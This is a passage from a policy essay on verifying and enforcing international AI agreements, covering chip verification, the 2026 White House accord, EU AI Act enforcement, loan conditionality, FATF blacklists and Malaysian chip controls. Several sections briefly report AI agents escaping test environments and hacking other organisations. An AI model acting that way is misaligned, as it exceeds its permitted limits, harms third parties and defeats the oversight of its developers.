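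*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches that states could eventually use to check compliance. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of the technology did not exist yet, and some had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

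AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, largely because it relies on simpler methods. Inspectors would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. The article suggests that inspectors might also use AI agents to search company records for possible violations. The two assessments are compatible. Governments could probably send inspectors into data centres fairly soon if the owners and host states let them in, but checking workloads without exposing company secrets needs equipment that is not ready.

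Rivals could develop some of this equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs the benefits of joint research against the risk of giving away dangerous capabilities or sensitive information, and concludes that verification is one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Each side would also find it easier to trust a device it had helped design.

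| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness | Help needed from the host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | That a chip is within some distance of a server | Who uses the chip, and for what | Software exists for some recent chips | Little, until a chip stops answering |
| Chip register | Who should have which chips | Smuggled and older chips | Technically simple, but needs an agreement | Records of imports and resales |
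| Satellite images | That a large site exists, and its rough size | Small sites, and all workloads | Researchers use it now | None |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Sites that nobody has declared or found | Familiar from nuclear plants and banks | Consent and a legal right of entry |
| Workload records | How much training took place | Work that the operator leaves out | Ordinary logs exist, but tamper-resistant and confidential checks need more research | Little if the home state can order the operator to report, otherwise an order of its own |

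Some methods of checking compliance therefore depend on acts that only the host state can perform, but others do not. Satellite imaging does not need the host state, and the argument that location checks need it is weak. Whether workload records need it depends on the operator's nationality. The United States can claim jurisdiction over most of the world's compute, so it could order much of the reporting itself.

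The premise is strongest once a remote check has raised a suspicion. If 300 chips in a Gulf data centre stop responding, the exporter knows something has happened, but someone has to enter the building to tell a power failure from a theft. If it was a theft, local police have to find the thieves. A host state that cares little about the agreement can do the most damage at this point by delaying.

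### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify states instead of companies. A state would pass if its rules for AI met agreed minimum standards and its regulators enforced them. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could stop exporting chips to that state.

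The idea draws on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits national regulators and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from countries with poor oversight. It also resembles the Financial Action Task Force's blacklisting of states with weak controls on money laundering.

Auditing a regulator exposes fewer company secrets than inspecting a developer. But the host state's officials would do the daily checking, so their commitment and competence would matter more than under direct inspection. A government could pass the required law, give the regulator no budget and still obtain a certificate, unless the auditors examined real cases as well as the law.

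Losing a certificate could cost a state a great deal every year, which is the kind of recurring loss the inequality requires. But the penalty would fall on the whole economy even if only one company had broken the rules, so the organisation might hesitate to impose it. Other states also seem unlikely to refuse to certify the United States while they depend on American chips. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether a foreign AI model had helped to design a car.

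A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, relies less on national regulators. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and verify directly how their owners used them. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the 30-day run in the example, and require registration of clusters larger than about 16 H100s. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Such research can be much harder to detect than a large training run, because some of it needs only a few people and a small computer.

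The drafters think the plan would work technically if states adopted it now, but say that advances in AI could weaken it. If a new training method needed a tenth of the computation, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do the work of 10,000. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that it might leak sensitive information to inspectors. The loss of that lead makes US agreement especially doubtful, and the drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist.

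### The White House Accord

The accord that six American companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 is much less demanding. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to National Law Review, the one-page text describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, for instance for dangerous biological or hacking capabilities.
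- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judged the accord by the standard for CFIUS agreements. The committee can require companies to reduce security risks from foreign investment, and by law its agreements with them must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable.

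The accord does poorly on effectiveness. The former official objected that it leaves the companies with the same commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful capabilities. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike those words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken them. The signatories also make the somewhat firmer statement that their companies "are committed to doing this", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but they do not define the "robust" controls.

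Verification is also difficult. National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no testing method, and does not require companies to publish the results. A company could choose and pay its own auditor, whose findings would go to the company's board. The text gives no foreign government or testing body a right to see them.

The accord also names no agency to supervise compliance and no penalty for failure. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and, within 120 days, report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

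The companies have since accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Since that is only an aim, missing it would hardly be a breach. At least one duty is fairly easy to check, because from January a journalist can ask any of the six companies to name its auditor, although the auditor's competence and access remain open questions.

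### How companies kept earlier promises

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple later became the sixteenth. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models, to share information about risks and to protect model weights from theft.

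Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

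The method measures what companies disclose. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, even if it has good security reasons to say little. Nor does a high score mean that a company has its models under control. In July 2026 OpenAI, the top scorer, disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

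The pledges may also have weakened with the change of president. After Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an earlier MIT Technology Review assessment, which found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on public reporting. It was unclear how much of this progress the companies would have made without the pledges.

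At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They were to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises, especially the deadline, are clearer than most of the 2023 commitments.

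*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. The frameworks generally lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear points at which the company would pause development.

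A company could keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework and still score badly, because the commitments did not require it to satisfy all 65 criteria. The study shows how much a company can leave out when it writes its own duties. The 2026 accord leaves companies similar freedom, and the former CFIUS official considers it even less detailed than the commitments of 2023.

### The case for voluntary terms

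Companies can adopt voluntary terms quickly and revise them when the technology changes. National Law Review argues that detailed safety rules could soon become obsolete, while a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing might last longer. On this view, the accord could be a trial run for a law, and its text suggests that it may later make sense to "codify" the steps. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions unanswered.

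The earlier commitments support this defence to some extent. They gave outsiders something to measure, and Google and Salesforce published reports on their progress. A company can also go further without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its systems and training. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators could detect a problem during training, when a response is most useful.

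Agreements between companies to slow down face greater legal obstacles. Holland & Knight warn that American courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output by competitors. If a court decided that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, the companies' concern for safety would probably not make it lawful. Companies that jointly punished a rival for moving too fast would presumably run a similar risk. Customers, investors or the government would therefore have to penalize a breach, unless Congress gave the companies an exemption.

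Critics doubt that reputation will be enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The inequality suggests that he is right about the most expensive promises. Hiring an auditor costs a large developer little, so fear of embarrassment may well make it comply. Holding back a finished model while a competitor launches one could cost billions, a much larger loss than the damage from a critical newspaper article.

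### The EU's power to fine model providers

The European Union backs its AI rules with legal penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers must, for instance, document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

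Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's powers escalate. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a failure or a serious risk, it can require changes, restrict the model or order the provider to withdraw it from the market. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding, and this could avoid a long dispute.

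The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, but the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* puts these failures under the same 3% limit. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

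An order to withdraw a model could cost a company more than a fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would be fined at most €600 million. If releasing a model without proper checks were worth €1 billion to it, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. If an order to leave the EU market cost the company €500 million a year, the total with d = 0.9 would be €4.5 billion, and a detection probability of about 0.22 would be enough to deter it. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam also thought an order to stop using a system could be worse than a fine, and expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

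| | Commitments of 2023 and 2024 | White House Accord | EU rules for model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Mostly broad promises, with a deadline for the Seoul frameworks | Four layers of control, and some dates since December | Documentation for all, and risk management for the most powerful models |
| Detection | Company disclosures and outside researchers | Auditors that the companies hire | Information requests, evaluations and whistleblowers |
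| Decision | Nobody | Each company's board committee | The Commission, subject to the courts |
| Cost | Reputation | Reputation | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |

The Commission used its powers within weeks, sending its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not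 published summaries of their training data.

The Commission has learned of the most serious incidents mainly from the companies themselves. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic told it, before telling the public, that their models had hacked into other organisations, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Staff can now report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. Help Net Security notes that the complaints tool for the general public does not cover model providers' duties.

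In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. It later asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies to its requests for information. The Commission had not yet found that either company had broken the law, and it had fined neither.

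Some lawyers object that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, while the incidents occurred during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The courts may have to decide whether the Act covers an unreleased model that carries out an attack.

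The EU wrote these rules and evidently wants to use them, but it is less clear that it has the capacity. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026 (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In a report that Christoph cites, the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain and other groups also complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop its own ways to check claims about compute use and test results.

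Political pressure could also delay a decision. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tension with Washington. The Commission doesn't need the US government's consent to fine an American developer that sells in Europe, but it has to consider how Washington might retaliate, including by restricting Europe's access to the next model.

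## Whether outside pressure can replace domestic commitment

Governments use fines, blacklists and the threat of withdrawn benefits to change what others do, even if their preferences stay the same. The second premise of the argument about ownership is that such pressure does not reliably replace domestic commitment. Agreements on AI are too recent to test this, but there is a longer record in two other fields. International lenders have attached conditions to loans for decades, and since 2000 a small group of states has used public lists to press others into adopting its rules on money laundering.

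### World Bank loans, 1980–95

In the 1980s, aid donors shifted much of their money from roads and dams to policy reform. The World Bank's adjustment loans supported changes such as freer trade or the sale of state companies, and came with dozens of conditions. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, asked whether the borrowers' politics or the Bank's efforts better explained which reforms succeeded. They started with 272 loans completed between 1980 and 1995. Because of gaps in the records, their main political analysis covered 220 loans, and 182 had nearly complete data.

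The outcomes came from the Bank's evaluation department, which had rated each programme a success or a failure. The department reports to the Bank's board and is independent of senior management. Its evaluators judged whether the larger reform had happened, so a government could meet many minor conditions and still fail. The ratings are subjective, but they fit other evidence. Successful programmes were associated with a fall in inflation of almost 33 percentage points within three years of ending.

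Of the 182 programmes, 117 succeeded and 65 failed. The two groups differed much more in their politics than in their loan terms.

| Average or share | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff weeks the Bank spent on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks the Bank spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |
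| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |

Dollar and Svensson could correctly classify 75% of the programmes as successes or failures using only elections, government crises, ethnic division and the leader's time in office. This was a modest improvement on predicting success every time, which would have been right for about 64% of them. They estimated that a recently elected government had a 95% chance of success, other things being equal, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years.

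Failed programmes received about 50% more supervision than successful ones, probably because staff spend more time on a loan that is going wrong. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson predicted each loan's staff time from features such as the region, the country's population and the size of the loan, which seemed not to affect success directly. They found no relationship between predicted staff time and success, for either preparation or supervision. The number of conditions had no visible relationship with success even without this correction.

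The correction roughly tripled the margin of error, which weakens this evidence. A moderate effect of the Bank's work, good or bad, could have gone unnoticed.

The study also provides little evidence about penalties, because the Bank hardly ever imposed them. It paid out almost all adjustment loans in full, even when governments had not met the conditions. In the 1980s, for example, the Bank approved four loans to Zambia worth $212 million and cancelled less than 2% of the money, although its evaluators later rated three of the four programmes as failures. Zambia was like the state in the earlier calculation that collects its reward whether or not it inspects anything. Dollar and Svensson therefore have good evidence that longer lists of conditions did not produce reform when governments could expect the money anyway, but a believable threat to stop paying might have worked better.

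They also could not compare reforms with and without loans, since nearly every reforming government had received outside finance. They accepted that a loan might help a sincere reformer bind itself to its reforms. They advised donors to find reformers rather than try to create them.

### Why the IMF interrupts programmes

The IMF does suspend loan payments to borrowers. If a periodic review finds that a borrower has missed a binding condition, the IMF's board must either waive the condition or withhold the next instalment. The economist Mauro Mecagni counted 51 interruptions in 36 programmes for poorer countries between 1986 and 1994. In 33 cases the government had not carried out its policies, in 10 the government itself had broken down, and in 8 it disagreed with the IMF about future reforms.

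In *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues (2003) measured implementation by program interruptions, compliance with the conditions, and the share of the promised money that the IMF paid out. Each measure can mislead, so it helps to use several. For instance, a country may draw less money than the IMF promised because its economy has recovered. They concluded that implementation depended primarily on domestic politics, including the strength of special interests.

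A larger study, *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021), contradicts this. It examined 668 IMF programmes approved between 1980 and 2009. Compliance problems interrupted 371 of them, and 241 of those never resumed. Permanent interruptions had no significant relationship with domestic political factors such as democracy, elections, government ideology or state capacity, but they became more likely as the number of binding conditions rose. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between programmes, raised the likelihood by at least 2.4%, or by at least 11.5% when estimated with a method meant to isolate the effect of the conditions themselves.

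Reinsberg and colleagues trace the long lists of loan conditions to the IMF's internal bargaining. The department that knows the country drafts the programme, and then other departments add conditions that matter to them. Staff prefer to accept these additions rather than take a dispute to senior management, and their reputations suffer little if the programme fails. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian said nobody had expected the country to meet them all.

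Even a fully committed government can fail if the list of conditions is long enough. Suppose it has a 98% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others. It will meet all of them about 82% of the time if there are 10, but only about 40% of the time if there are 45.

The two main studies conflict less than they seem to. The World Bank's evaluators disregarded minor conditions, so adding a few more would not necessarily have changed a rating, whereas missing one binding condition can interrupt an IMF loan. Domestic politics may also have affected the IMF programmes indirectly. The IMF often sets fewer conditions for democratic governments because it expects opposition to reform, so a comparison of programmes with equal numbers of conditions will leave out some of democracy's effect.

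On the second premise, the later study suggests that domestic politics do not fully explain failure. But it does not support heavier pressure, because more conditions were associated with more failures. An interruption is also a milder penalty than it looks. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis write in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* that countries routinely fail to implement the reforms and frequently return to the IMF to start again. A government that expects a new loan in a few years has less reason to fear losing its current one.

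### Measuring commitment before the outcome

None of these studies measured ownership directly. Dollar and Svensson used facts about the government and society, such as elections and ethnic division. Mourmouras and colleagues used indicators of domestic politics. Reinsberg and colleagues used indices of democracy, political constraints and state capacity, and acknowledged that they could not observe "political will". These measures describe the setting in which a government decides, so they are a poor substitute for knowing what it wants. For example, a newly elected president may oppose conditions that a long-serving autocrat would have accepted willingly.

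Another problem is that Dollar and Svensson counted government crises during the programme, so failing reforms may have caused some of them. The count is also less useful to a lender deciding whether to approve a loan, because the lender cannot know how many crises will follow.

Inferring ownership from success can exaggerate the effect of commitment. Suppose 50 committed governments and 50 uncommitted ones begin programmes, and 35 of the committed governments and 25 of the uncommitted ones succeed. Commitment raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. An evaluator who sees only the results, and assumes that the 60 successful governments were committed and the other 40 were not, would conclude that committed governments always succeed and uncommitted ones always fail. That evaluator would misjudge 40 of the 100 governments, because 25 uncommitted ones succeeded and 15 committed ones failed.

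Interviews held afterwards can produce the same mistake, because officials have reason to remember a successful programme as their own idea and may say that foreigners imposed a failed one.

A better study would gather the kinds of early evidence listed above for the components of ownership, and ask people who do not know the outcome to score the government's commitment. Governments that know about the test could fake some of this evidence, but faking commitment by spending money early would at least be expensive. The study would also need to include many uncommitted governments that faced strong pressure, because those are the cases that could refute the premise.

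### Laws that nobody carries out

Outsiders can observe some reforms more easily than others. *IMF Conditionality and the Local Ownership of Reforms* (2020) treats a loan agreement as an incomplete contract whose design depends partly on how well the lender can observe the reform and how much monitoring costs. Anyone can read a new law, but finding out whether officials apply it may take months of visits. A government under pressure therefore has a reason to pass the law without applying it.

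In *Looking Like a State* (2012), Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews use "isomorphic mimicry" to mean adopting the outward form of successful institutions without their function. A later chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describes a situation in which "looks like" substitutes for "does".

Their example from Mozambique concerns the management of public money. After its civil war, the country revised its financial laws and installed a modern computer system for government payments. It scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on an assessment that donors had designed. But it averaged a B on the indicators that measured changes in formal rules and a C on those that measured practice. Budget documents were exemplary, while reports on how the money was spent were weak or missing, especially from the units that delivered services and from powerful state companies.

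Officials in the ministries thought the new system was part of the problem. It required management skills they did not have and often did not suit their work. They said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In the terms used earlier for ownership, they lacked authorship and some of the necessary capacity, even if the finance ministry was enthusiastic. Money did move through the government more efficiently than before, so the reform was not a sham. The difference between a B and a C is modest, and a single country cannot show how common the problem is.

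Officials may copy a foreign model because they sincerely believe it will work. Donors encourage them by rewarding laws and training sessions, which are easy to list in an annual report. Pritchett and colleagues add that outsiders often give a new organisation tasks far beyond its abilities, which they call premature load bearing. When the organisation fails, donors may pay for more training or propose a better law, and the organisation is soon overburdened again.

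They see some promise in "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a measurable result, the government chooses how to achieve it, and the donor pays once an independent party verifies the result. They leave open whether donors would tolerate the risk of publicly backing a failure.

### The money-laundering blacklist

The best evidence against the second premise comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It was founded in 1989 to fight profits from the drug trade. It has only a few dozen members, but most countries have committed to its standards, often through one of nine regional bodies. About every ten years, experts examine a country's laws and visit the country to see how those laws work in practice. FATF's members then decide whether to put the country on a public list.

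The most severe listing calls on other states to take countermeasures, which can include cutting off financial transactions. Milder listings warn of deficiencies, and dozens of countries have received one since 2010. Lawfare, reviewing political scientist Julia Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, calls the process for evaluating countries technocratic.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that market pressure can make direct punishment by FATF unnecessary. Banks and investors treat a listing as information about risk and may restrict the country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to change policy. She found that officials and industry groups in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform at home because they feared being listed. Other governments complied reluctantly, either to stay off the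 list or to get off it. The political scientist Jason Sharman quotes an official who compared the prospect of listing to "a gun to the head".

So FATF has led governments to pass new laws they had little wish to pass, based on standards they had not written. This is an exception to the premise. It also shows that a small group can spread its rules widely without giving outsiders much say.

The financial effect of being listed is less certain. Morse estimated that cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what banks owe to foreigners, fell by about 14% after a listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets were enforcing the blacklist. A later reanalysis of the banking data found that missing figures had reduced Morse's sample from 47 countries to ten. With about four times as many observations, the estimated fall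 was under 3% and could easily have been due to chance.

The reanalysis also used a newer statistical method, designed for cases where countries are listed at different dates, and again found no clear effect. But the margin of error ran from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so this result cannot rule out Morse's estimate. The bankers and data suppliers the researchers interviewed gave a plausible reason for a small effect. Banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, which is more informative than a warning about a whole country.

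If the sceptics are right, governments passed laws to avoid a financial penalty that rarely came. Such a threat takes little effort from those who make it, because governments comply out of fear. It might also stop working suddenly if enough listed countries noticed that their banks had not suffered.

To test whether the laws changed what banks and other firms did, Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson posed as fictitious clients with suspicious features and asked firms around the world for financial services. Many firms were willing to help. Mentioning FATF's standards in the request made no significant difference to how firms responded or whether they followed the rules. These experiments are more than a decade old, and firms may check their customers more carefully now. But Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri's more recent research in sub-Saharan Africa also found governments presenting themselves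 as compliant while doing little about illicit finance.

Firms in the leading financial powers were among the worst offenders in the experiments, even though those states had helped write the standards and were promoting them abroad. Weak ownership among states that did not help write the standards therefore cannot fully explain why the standards failed in practice. A firm in a country that did help write them may want a customer's fee as much as a firm elsewhere does, and its regulator may be no more eager to check.

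### From loans and banks to chips

Chips and AI models resemble loans in some ways and bank accounts in others.

| | Loans | Money-laundering rules | Chips and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withhold the benefit | One lender, or a few | Many banks, each deciding for itself | A few companies and the US government |
| What outsiders can check easily | Laws and published budgets | Laws and regulations | Roughly how many chips a known site has |
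| What is harder to check | Whether officials apply the laws | Whether firms turn suspicious clients away | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Number of cases | Hundreds of programmes | Dozens of listed countries | A handful of agreements |

An exporter that releases chips in batches, as the IMF does with its loans, can still end up like the World Bank, delivering everything whether or not the host state keeps its commitments. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who wrote that both donors and recipients had incentives to move as much money as possible. Staff had often changed jobs by the time anyone evaluated the results. A chip company has a more obvious interest in making the next sale, and officials who have celebrated a large deal may not want to suspend it. Anyone relying on the threat to stop deliveries should therefore first ask who would lose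 money or be embarrassed by carrying it out.

The exporting state benefits from the small number of companies that can supply advanced chips or frontier models. FATF depends on a great many banks, so a client that one bank finds suspicious can try another, whereas a refusal by a chip or model supplier is harder to get round. The US government can also watch these suppliers more closely than any regulator can watch the world's banks. But under American rules, chip suppliers and data-centre operators are now also asked to check their customers. The field experiments give reason for caution about these checks, because an operator that profits from a customer may prefer not to learn too much about it.

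Many IMF borrowers need money urgently and have few alternatives, while a Gulf government seeking compute may be rich and able to wait, at least for a while. It can afford inspectors, so lack of money would be a poor excuse for not inspecting.

Dollar and Svensson's political predictors of reform apply poorly to data-centre inspections. Taken literally, their results imply that a long-serving unelected ruler is less likely to carry out reforms than a new democratic government. That may be true of trade reform, which hurts people throughout the economy, but letting inspectors into one data centre affects few people, and a ruler who wants the chips can probably order it.

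Researchers also cannot run the same statistics on so few agreements, because with only a handful of cases they cannot separate the effect of a threat from the other differences between, say, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. But an exporter with few buyers can learn much more about each one than the World Bank could about each of 272 programmes.

### Laws, conduct or neither

Outside pressure often gets laws passed but not carried out, because missing inspections are harder to detect than a missing law. Suppose a state sees no value in a rule for its own sake. It loses 1 by passing the law and another 9 by making officials carry out the inspections. Other states will impose a penalty of 12 if they discover that either is missing. They always notice a missing law, so the state passes one. If they notice missing inspections only one time in five, the expected penalty for neglecting them is 2.4, which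 is less than the 9 the state would lose by carrying them out. Inspections would be worthwhile for the state only if the chance of discovery exceeded three in four.

Outside pressure is most likely to produce laws when their text is easy to check and the government believes it will be penalized if it doesn't act. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has met both conditions fairly well. The government's belief may be enough even if the penalty is small in practice.

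Outside pressure is more likely to work when it demands a few countable acts, such as showing an inspector 150 randomly chosen chips, than when the result depends on the daily judgement of thousands of customs officers or bank clerks. The lending studies do not prove that pressure alone can achieve even the easier kind of change. Many reforms succeeded under World Bank loans, but nobody knows how many of those governments would have acted without the loans.

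Outside pressure changes neither laws nor conduct when a government receives the benefit whether or not it complies, as in Zambia, or when it cannot meet the conditions. Domestic opponents may also block the law, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

The second premise should therefore be narrower. Outside pressure can replace domestic commitment in getting laws passed, and it might also do so for conduct that outsiders can count, while the state still wants another delivery of chips. A buyer that expects no more deliveries loses that incentive to comply, like a borrower that has received its final instalment.

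## What host states did with terms set elsewhere

The third premise of the ownership argument is that when a few states write the terms, other states tend to lack commitment to them. Malaysia, Kenya, Britain and Australia offer some evidence. For each country, I need to know who wrote the terms, who in the country had to act on them, what the state enacted or paid for, what had happened by late 2026, and what besides ownership could explain the result.

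Some of these cases are better tests than others. Only Malaysia had to enforce controls on chips. Kenya and Britain expected to host data centres. Australia had no agreed terms to carry out when an American developer's agent got into a government website.

### Malaysia's permit for outgoing chips

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for American AI chips leaving the country, after allegations that smugglers were sending them on to China. The Malaysian government wrote the rule itself, but the aim of keeping the chips from China came from Washington, which was pressing Malaysia to stop the trade.

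Malaysian customs officers enforce the rule. On 15 October 2026 they found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips at the country's main airport, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Malaysia thu giữ 30 máy chủ chứa chip AI tiên tiến*. The shipment was worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), and the sender had declared it as electronic components. Officials linked the shipment to a ring behind five failed smuggling attempts, including one in June, when they seized 72 servers.

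These seizures do not show how many chips got through. If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, as is common, customs stopped about 800, a tiny number compared with Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China.

The rule also falls well short of what Washington wanted. In mid-November 2026 Malaysia still required no licence to import AI chips and did not make data centres disclose their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia moves no chips across the border, so it needs no permit. Nvidia did some of the checking instead. It asked its cloud partners for information about their customers and capped Chinese business at 49% of their services.

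These gaps are the best evidence of weak ownership in Malaysia. The government could probably have required data centres to name their customers, and its customs service had shown it could enforce a rule. But disclosure might have driven Chinese customers away from an industry that had become very important. Data centres and cloud services accounted for 35.2% of all investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

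### The trade agreement that lost its reward

Malaysia also accepted terms on export controls in its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia's trade minister had led its side of the negotiations, so the country helped write the terms, but it was bargaining under the threat of tariffs. According to the New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*, these had initially reached 47%, and the agreement cut them to about 19%.

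Articles 5.1 and 5.2 bear on chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* explains that Article 5.1 applies when Washington notifies Malaysia that the US has restricted imports from a third country. Malaysia may then adopt measures with equivalent effect or agree on a timeline to address a shared security concern. Article 5.2 covers alignment with US export controls. The trade ministry said that under Article 5.1 the two governments would discuss any action first, and that Malaysia would have to act only on matters of shared concern. On that reading, Malaysia could avoid a measure it disliked by denying that it shared the concern.

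On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the agreement. Washington replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff on all its trading partners, so Malaysia's competitors got the same rate without making any concessions. On 15 March the new Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void", as Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026) reported.

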